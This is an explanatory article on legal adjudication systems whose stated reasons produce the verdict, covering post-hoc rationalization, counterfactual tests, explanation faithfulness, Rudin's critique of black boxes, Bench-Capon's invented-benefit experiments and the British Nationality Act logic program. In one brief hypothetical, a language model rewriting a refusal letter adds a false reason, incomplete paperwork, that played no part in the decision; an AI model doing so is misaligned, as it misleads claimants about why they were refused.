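# Adjudication systems whose stated reasons are the decision procedure itself

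## What does it mean for the stated reasons to be the decision procedure?

Adjudication means deciding particular cases under general rules, as when a court convicts a defendant or a benefits office turns down a claim. Adjudicators usually owe the parties reasons, and they ordinarily reach a verdict first and then write down why. Lawyers and computer scientists have also built systems that work in the opposite order and can reach a verdict only through the reasons given for it. Some apply a statute as a chain of if-then rules, some argue from precedents, and some run legislation as program code. The newest use language models, and either take the verdict from the reasoning the model writes out or have the model translate the case into logic for another program to solve.

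Suppose a statute grants a winter heating allowance to anyone who (a) is at least 66, (b) has an annual income below €15,000 and (c) lives alone. Ruth Adler, who claims the allowance, is 71 and has an annual income of €11,400. Her grandson, a student, sleeps in her spare room four nights a week during term.

One office decides such claims with a program. A clerk enters the applicant's age and income and answers yes or no to the third condition, and the program evaluates

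entitled = (age ≥ 66) and (income < 15,000) and (lives alone)

and prints each condition with its result. The clerk has answered "no" to the last, so the program refuses the allowance and the printout gives condition (c) as the ground. In another office an experienced official reads the same file, notices that Adler owns a large house on a good street, and feels that parliament never meant the allowance for people like her. He looks for a condition that will carry a refusal, settles on (c), and writes that with her grandson there most of the week she does not live alone. The two refusals could match word for word.

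*Stated reasons* are the grounds a decision-maker gives for a verdict, in words or in symbols. They are *faithful* if they actually produced the verdict, whether or not they are good reasons. The official's letter is a *post-hoc rationalization*, a set of reasons composed to support a verdict already reached on other grounds. A system is *faithful by construction* if its builders have designed it so that the verdict can be computed only through the stated reasons. The program is faithful by construction because the house is not among its inputs and it can reach a refusal only through one of the three conditions.

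American courts use the phrase "post hoc rationalization" in a narrower, procedural sense that depends on when the reasons were given. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court held an agency to the grounds it had invoked when it acted, and rejected most of what a new secretary had offered nine months later. Timing is good evidence of whether stated reasons are faithful, but not proof. In *Record Sufficiency*, a study of what decision records must preserve, Brandes (2026) points out that a record written afterwards may be accurate, but a reader cannot tell it from a rationalization. Reasons issued on the day of the decision can be just as hollow, as they are in Adler's second letter.

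### Faithful, persuasive, right

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities in explanations of language-processing models: "plausibility", which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and "faithfulness", which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case.

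They also deny that people can assess faithfulness by reading explanations, since anyone who already understood the model would not need one. Showing that users make better decisions with explanations does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions as a result, although the highlighted words played no part in any answer. Some engineers have openly pursued plausibility. *Rationalization* (2017) describes a network that turns a software agent's states and actions into the sort of account a human would give of similar behaviour, and explicitly allows that the account need not match how the agent decided.

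Whether a decision is legally correct is another separate question. If a programmer had typed 10,000 instead of 15,000, the program would refuse Adler because of her income and the printout would accurately report that reason, but the refusal would be unlawful. The official's refusal, by contrast, may be exactly what the statute requires.

The US Supreme Court had to separate these properties in 2019, when the Commerce Secretary defended adding a citizenship question to the census. He said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. According to Justia's summary of *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), he had taken steps towards the question a week into his tenure with no concern for that Act, and his staff had tried to elicit requests from other agencies first. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2019), the Court found the rationale reasonable and reasonably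 explained, but struck the decision down because the rationale was contrived. Justice Thomas objected that the majority had invalidated the action only because it doubted "the sincerity of the agency's otherwise adequate rationale" (quoted in Route Fifty, *Supreme Court Rejects ‘Contrived’ Defense of Citizenship Question on 2020 Census*, 2019).

Thomas's objection applies to every design whose selling point is faithfulness. If the reasons would justify the verdict, why care whether they caused it? The majority answered that courts and the public can scrutinize only genuine reasons. Adler has a more practical reason to care. If she is told that her grandson is the obstacle, she may ask him to move out and then reapply. The first office will then grant her the allowance, but the official at the second will look for another condition. A similar interest lies behind American credit law, which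 requires lenders to give applicants they turn down the "principal reasons". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) reads the rule and its purposes as a demand for faithful reasons.

### The realist charge

In the early twentieth century, the American legal realists accused judges of working like the second official. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism in Legal Philosophy* describes their thesis as the claim that, in most litigated cases, the legal reasons available to a judge do not single out one result, and considerations outside the law, such as fairness or commercial custom, explain the outcome. Hutcheson (1929), a federal trial judge in Texas, put it more bluntly in *The Judgment Intuitive*. He described brooding over hard cases until a hunch arrived, and treated the written opinion as a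 "rationalization" of the result. In one patent case, he found infringement on a hunch, then wrote an opinion so learned that both sides accepted it.

Hutcheson meant this as praise of good judging. He also conceded that a judge needs some legal category that at least appears to support the hunch, and feels uncomfortable without one. So even on his account, the need for reasons rules out verdicts that nobody could write up, and the faithfulness of an opinion may be a matter of degree. A hunch can also be expert. *Skilful legal judgment and varieties of intuition* (Ralli, 2025) treats intuition as a skill that guides a lawyer's attention. But the opinion the losing party reads may still omit the grounds for a skilled hunch.

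### Four steps from statute to letter

The realist charge does not apply to the program, but only for the part of the decision it makes. Getting from a statute to a letter of refusal takes four steps. *Interpretation* turns legal text into rules, and *classification* brings the facts of the case under legal terms. *Inference* draws the verdict from the rules and the classified facts, and *wording* turns the verdict into written reasons. In Adler's case, the program performs inference, and people or other software did the other steps.

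Someone first had to decide what "lives alone" means. Suppose that under the ministry's guidance, no other adult may sleep at the address more than three nights a week. The statute doesn't include this limit. If the refusal cites only the statute, Adler never learns that her claim was refused because of the limit.

The clerk then has to count the nights the grandson stays. He stays four nights a week, but only in term, which averages about 2.3 nights a week over a year with thirty weeks of term. Whether Adler passes depends on whether the clerk looks at a week in November or at the whole year. Suppose the clerk has also noticed the large house and picks November for that reason. The program will still report, truthfully, that it refused the claim because condition (c) failed. The inference is faithful but the classification is not, because the clerk's choice of period was based on the house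 and determined the outcome. Hutcheson's judge acts at this same step by selecting the category that will yield a proper result.

The wording of a justification can also differ from the inference behind the decision. *A decision-support system applied to Law* (2026) describes a system in which one module reasons by rules and another generates the justification, presenting the conclusion with the legal sources of the rules that led to it. This link to the rules can keep the text faithful to the reasoning, but an office could choose to leave it out. If the office had a language model rewrite the printout as a kinder letter, and the model added that Adler's paperwork was incomplete, she would receive a reason that played no part in the refusal.

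Sharper drafting makes a rule easier to interpret, but only up to a point. "Lives alone" has what philosophers, following Friedrich Waismann and H. L. A. Hart, call *open texture*, meaning that nothing settles in advance how the term applies to cases nobody foresaw. Suppose an agency sends Adler a different stranger each week as a live-in carer. She never spends a night alone, although she shares her household with no one. Under the three-night rule, she would be refused, but whoever wrote the rule was thinking of partners and lodgers. Lawyers disagree about how much this undermines decision by rule. It matters for faithfulness because somebody has to choose how the term applies, when writing the rule or when applying it, and the printout will not show that choice unless the designers provided a place to record it.

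"Faithful by construction" is therefore a claim about particular steps, and an auditor should treat it as one. Jacovi and Goldberg give the same advice about models whose makers advertise them as inherently interpretable. Researchers had put attention mechanisms, the parts of a neural network that weight some input words above others, in that class, but later work cast doubt on whether the weights explain the output. Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn", arguing that an interpretation approximates the real process and so must lose information. Adler's printout records the computation itself without approximating it, so their argument applies only when someone offers the printout as an account of how the office, including the clerk, came to refuse her.

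### The counterfactual test and its limit

An outsider could usually find out which office Adler is dealing with by using the *counterfactual test*, which means changing one stated reason or fact, holding the rest fixed, and seeing whether the verdict changes as it should. Lawyers use a similar test for causation, the but-for test, under which a defendant's act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. In *Bostock v. Clayton Cty*, a job discrimination case, the U.S. Supreme Court described the method as an instruction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes."

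If an official's letter gives Adler's grandson as the reason for refusing his claim, then removing the grandson from the file and changing nothing else should turn the refusal into an award. If the official would still refuse, the letter was unfaithful. The test also works on facts that nobody mentioned. If the official would pay Adler if he lived in a modest flat, with the grandson still in the file, then Adler's house influenced the decision.

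Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, ran a test of this second kind on real judges. A judge's first decision in a case would influence a second, so they compared groups of judges. They gave 31 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a war-crimes appeal, and randomly varied whether a precedent favoured the defendant and whether the defendant was a remorseful conciliator or a man who ridiculed the tribunal. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the two defendants' convictions differed by 45 percent. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and other legal and policy points but did not mention the defendant's character.

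That is close to what the realists predicted, though the evidence has limits. Posner and Saran (2026), who repeated the experiment with a language model as judge in *Judge AI*, note that the original sample was small, that the precedent did not bind the judges, and that remorse might bear on whether a defendant had a guilty mind. Spamann's (2021) follow-up, *Judges in the Lab*, tested 299 judges from seven countries and again found little sign that precedent affected their decisions. However, comparing groups cannot identify which individual opinions were rationalizations.

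The test fails when two reasons are each sufficient, because removing one leaves the verdict unchanged. This limit matters for every system in this field. If Adler's income is raised to €16,000 and the grandson is kept, she fails two conditions, either of which is enough for refusal. The program still refuses her if only the grandson is removed or only the income is lowered, so a naive tester would conclude that neither reason mattered. Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) gives the classic illustration of a firing squad in which two bullets strike at the same moment and each would have killed without the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, courts universally impose liability when each of two culpable acts was sufficient for the harm.

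For rules of Adler's type, the problem arises only with refusals. An award requires all three conditions, so changing any one of them will overturn it. But one failed condition is enough for a refusal, so the test clearly identifies the reason only when exactly one condition has failed.

Formal measures of faithfulness run into the same difficulty. Shanklin and colleagues compare several, among them two that test an explanation by deleting parts of the input. Write *s* = 1 for a refusal and *s* = 0 for an award, and count a deleted condition as met. Then

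comprehensiveness = *s*(whole file) − *s*(file without the stated reasons)

sufficiency = *s*(whole file) − *s*(stated reasons alone)

where a faithful explanation should score high on comprehensiveness and low on sufficiency. Let Adler's letter cite only her income. Without the income the grandson still sinks her, so comprehensiveness is 1 − 1 = 0, the worst result on this file. The income alone also sinks her, so sufficiency is 1 − 1 = 0, and that is the best. A letter citing both reasons scores 1 and 0, which is ideal on each measure. Shanklin and colleagues prove that such measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and argue that the choice between them has to come from what the explanation is for. A claimant who wants to know what to change needs the letter with both reasons.

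One repair is to neutralize the rival reason before testing. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) summarizes the general idea as looking for a but-for cause under some contingency that holds certain other variables fixed, if necessary at values they did not actually have. If the test sets Adler's income to €14,000, the grandson makes a difference again.

Harder cases arise when one reason prevents another from being applied. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that checks credit scores only for men and rejects everyone else. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her score and still rejected her. It would also have rejected her if her score had been good, because it would never have looked at it. Yet her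 sex clearly caused the rejection. Showing this requires changing her sex while holding fixed the fact that she never failed a credit check. The number of combinations of facts one might hold fixed grows exponentially with the size of the model, so Urbaniak and colleagues estimate the answer by sampling.

A changed verdict is better evidence, but it doesn't show how the official reached it. If he pays once the grandson has gone, he may be applying condition (c), or he may feel sorry for a woman living alone in a big house. An auditor can settle this question for the program by reading its *reasoning trace*, the record of intermediate steps, which shows which conditions the program checked and which failed. There is no such record of the official's reasoning, so the auditor has to keep changing the facts and observing his verdicts.

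## Why not learn verdicts from past cases and explain them afterwards?

Instead of applying rules, an office with thousands of decided claims on file could train a statistical model on them, use it to decide new claims, and have a second program explain each verdict. Nobody would have to define "lives alone", because the past decisions already reflect some reading of it. The model would go from facts to verdict in one calculation, with no separate steps of interpretation, classification and inference to inspect. The explanation would come after the verdict, as it did in the official's letter to Ruth Adler. But the official wanted to hide the real basis for his decision, while the designers of explanation programs try to find the basis for the model's.

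The approach is most attractive where legal terms have open texture. In *A history of AI and Law in 50 papers* (Bench-Capon, Araszkiewicz and colleagues, 2012), three of the contributors, Borges, Bourcier and Bourgine, recommend neural networks for law. These are programs with many numerical weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs match the examples. The three argue that such networks can handle the gaps and contradictions of real legal material, and that their reasoning can be explained.

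### Rudin's objection

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people should not rely on explanations produced afterwards when much is at stake. A "black box" is a model that is secret or too complicated for anyone to follow. An explanation is usually a second, simpler model that reproduces most of the black box's outputs. Rudin reasons that it can't match the black box in every case, because if it did, it could replace the black box. If the two agree in 90 percent of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10 percent, and a reader who can't tell which cases those are can't rely on it in any particular case.

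Even an explanation that matched every verdict could give the wrong reasons. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Their model depended on race, and they accused COMPAS of depending on it too. Rudin answers that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that doesn't.

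The usual defence of black boxes is that they are more accurate. Rudin calls this trade-off a myth, at least for data that someone has already organized into meaningful features. On data from Broward County in Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted arrests about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. One of the rules predicts an arrest for anyone with more than three prior offences. An algorithm found the list by minimizing

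share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. At λ = 0.01, a further rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place.

The list is faithful by construction, even though a machine learned it from data. A nineteen-year-old man can read exactly why it predicts his arrest, and he can object that being young and male is no ground for detaining him. Rudin's evidence on accuracy is also easier to apply to arrest records than to Adler's claim, which offers no meaningful features to learn from until somebody settles what "lives alone" means. Rudin concedes that interpretable models take expertise and heavy computation to build, and that some applications might need a black box, though she says she has never encountered such an application.

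The best reply to Rudin is that an explanation can be useful without being complete. In one of her own examples, a neural network for reading X-rays had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which described the equipment and not the patient. She grants that even an after-the-fact explanation would have exposed this. She would call such explanations "summary statistics", but a summary may be all an auditor needs. If a summary showed that house values influenced refusals of the heating allowance, Adler's lawyer could use it to start an appeal.

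Adler herself needs more, because she will act on what she is told. Some explanation programs for people in her position report the smallest change that would have reversed the verdict, such as $1,000 less debt for someone refused a loan. Rudin objects that the smallest change differs from person to person and may depend on circumstances not in the database.

Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome*, had a lawyer judge such after-the-fact explanations. They trained and tested a network to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation, using 3,146 cases, half of them with violations. The network's F1 score, which reflects both missed and false findings of violation, was 0.77 out of 1. Two techniques then extracted the passages on which the predictions supposedly rested.

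The better technique scored 0.78 on a version of comprehensiveness and 0.61 on a version of sufficiency, rescaled so that higher is better on both. Randomly chosen words scored 0.45 and 0.25. But a legal expert read the extracts from ten cases in which the Court had found a violation, and in seven of them the better technique's extracts neither supported that finding nor were sufficient for it. The same was true of the other technique's extracts in nine cases. Many extracts were fragments such as "stated that, based".

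The test was small, with ten cases and one expert. Its result may mean that the techniques missed what the network relied on, or that the network really did rely on scraps. Namazov and colleagues also mention a reply by the sociologist Elena Esposito, who holds that decisions need explaining, not the internal processes of machines. On that view, the expert's verdict is what matters, and the expert rejected these extracts. But testing whether the network uses the right grounds requires cases whose grounds are known in advance.

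### An invented benefit

Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, obtained such cases by inventing a law. His fictional benefit helps pensioners with the cost of visiting a husband or wife in hospital. A claimant must

1. be of pensionable age, 60 for a woman and 65 for a man;
2. have paid contributions in four of the last five relevant years;
3. be the patient's spouse;
4. not be absent from the UK;
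5. have capital of no more than £3,000;
6. live within 50 miles of the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, or beyond 50 miles if the patient is an out-patient.

A program generated 2,400 training cases. Half the claimants met every condition. The other 1,200 were in six groups of 200, each designed to fail one particular condition, and the program filled in their remaining facts at random. Bench-Capon added 52 irrelevant facts to the 12 relevant ones and trained three networks, with one, two and three layers of units between input and output. On 2,000 new cases, the networks gave the right verdict 99.25, 98.90 and 98.75 percent of the time, respectively.

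He then tested the networks on claimants aged 0 to 100 who met every condition except possibly the one on age. The networks with one and two layers would have paid a pensioner's benefit to a small child. The third took some account of age, but its threshold was far too low, and its age gap between men and women was fifteen years instead of the five in the rule. All three treated the distance condition as met at any distance.

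They could score so well because most refusals among the test cases had several sufficient reasons, which is also the situation in which the counterfactual test fails. A model that ignores a condition misjudges only claims that fail that condition and no other. Suppose 20 of the last 1,000 claims for the heating allowance failed, like Adler's, solely because the claimant did not live alone. A model that ignored living arrangements but was otherwise perfect would misjudge those 20 and score 98 percent.

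Bench-Capon did a similar sum for his own data. Let a network know *k* of the six conditions and assume that the rest are met, and let a random claimant fail any given condition half the time. There are 200 × (6 − *k*) claimants built to fail a condition that the network doesn't know. It pays one of them only if he or she happens to meet all *k* conditions that it does know, which has a probability of 1/2ᵏ. So

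claimants wrongly paid = 200 × (6 − *k*) / 2ᵏ

If the network has learned one condition, it wrongly pays 500 people. That number falls to 200 with two conditions, 75 with three and 25 with four. Twenty-five errors in 2,400 cases is an accuracy of about 99 percent, close to what the networks achieved. When Bench-Capon tested them on refused claims that each failed a single condition, accuracy fell to between 72 and 77 percent.

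He then retrained the networks on these single-failure refusals. The three-layer network never got much above 80 percent, but the other two now scored about 98 percent on single-failure cases. The age rule was still too generous, with women qualifying at 45 and men at 50, but the five-year gap between them was correct. The one-layer network scored 99.25 percent on the original test, the same as before retraining, so that score didn't show that the network had begun to take age into account.

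### Testing one condition at a time

The failure could have been due to the data and training methods of 1993, which have since improved. In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) repeated the experiment with modern software, averaging over fifty runs. They also turned Bench-Capon's probing into a general method. A tester checks that a model is accurate, builds sets of cases in which the verdict depends on one chosen condition, then measures the model's accuracy on each set. This applies the counterfactual test to many cases at once, with rival reasons ruled out beforehand.

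The one-layer networks gave these results, in percent correct:

| Training cases | Original kind of test | Single-failure test | Age test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400, other facts random | 99.0 | 72.4 | 52.1 | 50.1 |
| 50,000, other facts random | 99.8 | 81.0 | 60.2 | 64.4 |
| 2,400, single failures | 96.1 | 90.5 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| 50,000, single failures | 99.6 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 97.2 |

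Half the claimants in the distance test were entitled, so a network that paid everybody would score 50 percent, and the first network scored almost exactly that. Training on twenty times as much data helped only modestly. Choosing better cases helped far more, since a network trained on 2,400 single failures learned both conditions better than one trained on 50,000 cases of the other kind. Of the two networks trained on 2,400 cases, the one that had learned neither condition scored higher on the original kind of test, so an office choosing by that score would have picked it.

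Steging and colleagues also tested networks on real law, the articles of the Dutch civil code on when a person must repair damage. They reduced the articles to ten yes-or-no facts, which gives 1,024 possible cases, 112 of them with a duty to repair. Networks trained on 500 cases scored 98 to 99 percent on a general test, but their verdicts depended little on imputability, the requirement that the act can be attributed to the person who did it.

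Mistakes about imputability barely lowered accuracy on the general test because few cases depend on that requirement alone. Any one of three grounds satisfies it, so only 16 of the paper's 912 cases without a duty fail on imputability alone. Since half the cases in the general test carried no duty, a network that ignored the requirement altogether would lose 16/912 × ½, or 0.9 percentage points. Steging and colleagues report that the networks wrongly found a duty in 87.5 percent of cases where the act was not imputable. The networks' accuracy of 91 to 94 percent on the full imputability test implies a lower share, between about half and three-quarters, which would still be a serious fault in a court.

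The gap is not always so wide. In *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data* (2023), Steging, Renooij and Verheij generated cases from legal experts' model of the right to a fair trial, which grouped 32 factual factors under five issues. On a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance, networks trained on 5,000 cases scored 99.49 overall, and 93.09 and 94.94 on the two most complex issues. Retraining on cases decided by a single issue improved both the grounds of the decision and its accuracy, raising the two issue scores to 98.34 and 99.08 and the overall score to 99.90.

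The same experiments also show a limit of incomplete explanations. SHAP, a standard tool that estimates how much each input contributes to an output, showed that the networks used all 32 factors, but it could not show whether they combined them correctly. In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) had already found that SHAP and a similar tool, LIME, have this limit, since a network can rely on the relevant facts and still apply an unsound rule to them. The team has since extended its generated tests to language models, using puzzles about witnesses who accuse one another of lying, in *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2025).

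### Who knows the conditions?

All of these tests require someone who already knows the conditions. Bench-Capon could see that the network had missed two conditions only because he had written all six, and he concluded that judging a network's grounds requires independent knowledge of the field. An office with that knowledge could write the conditions into a program and skip the training. The verdicts would then depend on those conditions by design, and nobody would have to test whether a network had learned them.

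That is a reason to prefer rules where stated reasons matter, but it does not show that hand-built rules are more accurate. In every experiment with generated cases, rules determined which verdicts counted as correct, so a program containing the same rules would score 100 percent by definition. Real verdicts also reflect habits and interpretations that aren't in any statute, like the three-night limit in Adler's case. A network trained on real verdicts might predict the next one better than a program written from the statute alone, whether or not those habits are lawful.

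The networks in the experiments learned nearly everything when they were given enough cases that failed on only one condition, so networks are not bound to miss conditions. Real files may contain plenty of such cases. Bench-Capon suggests that people tend to claim a benefit only when they have some chance of getting it, so those who are refused will usually fail narrowly, on one or two conditions. But this assumes that claimants understand the rules, and an office that has never worked out the conditions cannot check whether its own files fit this pattern.

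## How does a rule-based system derive a verdict and its reasons from a statute?

An office that knows the conditions can write them as rules for a program to apply. Bench-Capon (1989), in *Deep Models, Normative Reasoning and Legal Expert Systems*, explains why such rules have to come from the law and not only from experience. An experienced immigration official may guess travellers' nationality quite well from accent, dress and bearing, and a programmer could turn those guesses into rules. But nobody could use that program to decide who is a citizen, however accurate it was, because an accent has no legal force. A doctor can act on a correct diagnosis without hearing the explanation, but Bench-Capon argues that a legal decision is worthless without the argument that leads to it, and that only certain kinds of argument count.

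### Takeovers as patterns

McCarty's *Reflections on "Taxman"* (1977) presented one of the earliest programs of this kind. TAXMAN dealt with a very narrow subject, the reorganization of companies under US tax law (Kluwer Tax Blog, *The Marriage of Artificial Intelligence and Tax Law*, 2019). When one company takes over another, shareholders who give up their shares normally owe tax on any gain, but not if the deal fits one of several definitions in the tax code. In a "B-reorganization", for instance, one company must acquire shares in another, pay for them only with its own voting shares, and control the other company immediately afterwards.

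In the Canadian Society for Computational Studies of Intelligence's *Proceedings of the Third Biennial Conference* (1980), McCarty and his colleague N. S. Sridharan showed how TAXMAN II, a rebuilt version of the program, can check a deal against this definition. It stores the facts of a case as a network of objects and the relations between them. In one example, a company called New Jersey has issued 294,271 common shares, and a person called Phellis owns 250 of them. A transfer changes the network from one state to the next, so a share can have one owner at time 1 and another at time 2.

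The legal category is a pattern with blanks for the acquiring company, the acquired company and the dates, and the program tries to fill the blanks from the network. If it finds no "acquisition" or "control" in the network, it expands these terms into simpler patterns. An acquisition is a series of exchanges, an exchange is a pair of transfers, and control is ownership of a certain percentage of the other company's shares. The program keeps expanding until it finds a match or has nothing left to expand. It then returns true, false or unknown, together with the part of the pattern that produced the result, so nobody has to compose a reason afterwards. If the acquirer had paid partly in cash, the match would fail on the requirement of voting shares, and the program could report that as its reason.

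McCarty argued in *Some Requirements for a Computer-Based Legal Consultant* (1980) that corporate tax, which many lawyers find baffling, is easier for a computer than the assault cases and simple contracts that first-year law students study. Students find those cases easy because they already know how people get hurt and what people in business expect of each other, but a program lacks this knowledge. Corporate tax requires less of it because lawyers have built commercial law in layers. They define rights over ordinary things, treat those rights as tradable things, and then define further rights over them. In McCarty's words, the abstractions at the top are "drained of much of the content of the ordinary world".

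So lawyers have done most of the classification before a corporate tax case begins. Something counts as a share because a company issued it as one, but someone has to judge whether a shove in a crowded bar was an assault. Deciding whether Ruth Adler "lives alone" for her heating allowance claim is more like judging the shove, even though her claim looks much simpler than a takeover.

McCarty and Sridharan called the original TAXMAN "seriously deficient" as a model of legal reasoning. Its patterns suited precise statutory rules, but even in corporate tax, judges reshape some concepts, such as "taxable income", as they argue about new cases. For these concepts, McCarty and Sridharan proposed storing a concrete example, called a prototype, along with ways of turning one example into another, called deformations.

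Their theory's main illustration was *Eisner v. Macomber*, a 1920 US Supreme Court case. A company had given its shareholders extra shares instead of cash, and the Court had to decide whether the new shares were taxable income. Justice Pitney, writing for the majority, compared the company to one that keeps its profits and distributes nothing, since every shareholder still owned the same fraction of the same business. Justice Brandeis dissented, comparing the new shares to a cash dividend that the shareholders had immediately spent on more shares. Each justice could start from an example whose tax treatment was familiar and deform it until it became the disputed case.

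More than a decade passed before anyone fully implemented the theory. McCarty (1995), in *An Implementation of Eisner v. Macomber*, attributes the delay to the limited programming languages of the time and the lack of a precise definition of a prototype. His program reconstructs the arguments of both justices, which is closer to how lawyers argue than the simpler patterns were. But matching a deal against the definition of a B-reorganization produces a verdict along with its reasons. When there are good arguments for opposite verdicts, someone still has to choose between them, on grounds that may appear in neither argument.

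### The British Nationality Act as rules

*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes how a group at Imperial College London translated most of the British Nationality Act 1981 into precise rules, written in a form of logic that the programming language Prolog can execute. The group chose the Act because it was controversial, fairly self-contained and so new that no case law had yet complicated it. Fariba Sadri, then a student, did the translation in July and August 1983 without expert legal help. She translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages into about 500 rules. By December, about 150 of the rules were running on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory.

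Each rule has the form "A if B and C", with one conclusion and any number of conditions. Section 1(1) of the Act covers people born in the United Kingdom once the Act was in force, which it was from 1 January 1983. It makes them citizens if either parent was a citizen or "settled" in the country when they were born. In simplified form, the rule is

*x* acquires citizenship on date *d* under section 1(1) if

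- *x*'s birthplace is in the UK, and
- *d* is *x*'s date of birth, and
- *d* is 1 January 1983 or later, and
- at least one parent of *x* was a citizen or settled in the UK on *d*.

Prolog works backwards through such a rule. To prove the conclusion, it tries to prove each condition in turn. If a condition is the conclusion of another rule, it tries to prove that rule's conditions. Otherwise, it looks up the answer, calculates it or asks the user. Some questions require an expert, such as whether someone had a right to live in Britain under an earlier immigration Act.

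This rule took several attempts to write. An early version concluded only that *x* is a citizen. But section 1(3) lets some children register later if they did not become citizens under the earlier subsections, so the program had to keep track of the section and the date. Because of other sections, every rule about parents needed a date as well. Under the Act, a man was the father only of his legitimate children, but a child could become legitimate when its parents married, and so acquire a father after birth.

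Some clauses required guesses about what the drafters had meant. One covers people who would have become citizens if they had not died. Taken literally, it would lead to endless speculation about how their lives might have gone. Sergot and colleagues decided that the drafters had only wanted to avoid repeating a long list of conditions, so they wrote a second set of rules for people who had met the conditions before their deaths. People had to finish all of this interpretation before the program could infer anything.

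### Why and how Peter is a citizen

In the published example, a user asks whether Peter, who was born in the UK on 3 May 1983, was a British citizen on 16 January 1984, and under which section. To be a citizen on that date, Peter must be alive, have acquired citizenship by then and not have lost it. The program prompts the user to enter when he was born, whether he has died, whether he was born in the UK, and then who his father is.

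The user types "why" instead of giving a name, and the program responds with the chain of rules that led to its question. Peter's father is a parent of Peter. If that parent was a citizen on 3 May 1983, Peter has a qualifying parent. If Peter has a qualifying parent, he acquired citizenship that day under section 1(1), and if he has not lost it since, he was a citizen on the date in question. The program also lists the conditions it has already established, such as Peter's place of birth.

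The user now enters the name William, and the program checks whether William was a citizen when Peter was born. William was born in 1952, too early for section 1(1). The user answers no to questions about whether he was found abandoned as a baby and whether he was adopted. The next questions are about 31 December 1982, the day before the Act took effect. William was then a citizen of the United Kingdom and Colonies and had the right to live in the UK, which makes him a British citizen under section 11. The last question is whether Peter has renounced his citizenship or been deprived of it. He has not, so the program reports that Peter is a citizen under section 1(1).

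When the user types "how", the program shows the last rule it used and lists that rule's conditions with Peter's details filled in. The second condition is that Peter acquired citizenship on 3 May 1983. If the user types "how 2", the program shows the rule it used to derive that condition. The user can continue this way until he reaches the answers he supplied.

These answers are faithful because the program reached its verdict by using the rules it displays, so Rudin's objection to explanation programs does not apply. The "why" answers also show, before the verdict, which rule makes a question necessary. An official who asks a mother who her child's father is may be curious or hostile and can give any excuse for asking, whereas the program requests this information only when a rule depends on it.

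The "how" answer omits the program's questions about whether William was abandoned or adopted, because those routes to citizenship failed and contributed nothing to the proof. In the published dialogue, the program never asks about Peter's mother, since Prolog tries rules in the order the programmer wrote them and found a proof through the father first.

Suppose that Peter's mother is also a citizen. If a tester changes the file so that William no longer qualifies, the program will use the mother's status instead and still conclude that Peter is a citizen. Under the counterfactual test, William's status will then appear not to have mattered, even though the original proof relied on it. Unlike an award of Adler's allowance, an award of citizenship can have several sufficient reasons, because the Act offers six routes and a child needs only one qualifying parent. The program states the first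 reason it finds, which depends on the order of the rules.

### The abandoned baby

The program finds that someone is not a citizen when it has tried every way of showing that they are and failed, so there is no single chain of rules to replay. Prolog treats this failure as a kind of proof under *negation as failure*, where "not Q" holds when every way of showing Q has failed.

Negation as failure works well for exceptions. Section 11(1) makes certain people citizens, and section 11(2) excludes some of them. The program applies the general rule unless it can show that the exception covers the person. Some modern programming languages for legislation have this structure built in. But negation as failure is safe only under a closed-world assumption, that anything not known to be true is false. Sergot and colleagues concede that the assumption would fail if there were a way to become a citizen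 that the Act didn't cover. COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)* (2022), an assessment of the project from a legal point of view, makes a similar point about treating the Act as independent of other laws that could affect its meaning.

Section 1(2) caused the most instructive trouble. It covers newborn babies whom someone finds abandoned in the UK. Unless the contrary is shown, the law treats such a baby as born in the UK, after the Act took effect, to a parent who qualifies. A natural way to encode the part about parents is

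not [the baby was not born to a qualifying parent]

Suppose nobody knows who the parents are, and the programmer uses negation as failure for both occurrences of "not". The program then reasons as follows.

1. It tries to show that the baby has a qualifying parent. There are no parents on record, so it fails.
2. Because it failed, it concludes that the baby was not born to a qualifying parent.
3. The rule applies only if the program cannot show this. It has just shown it, so the rule doesn't apply, and the baby does not become a citizen under section 1(2).

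That is the opposite of what the Act provides. Ordinary logic would not help, because two negations cancel out and the program would again have to prove that the baby has a qualifying parent. The section exists to make that proof unnecessary. The inner "not" has to mean positive evidence that the parents don't qualify, and the outer "not" has to mean a failure to show such evidence.

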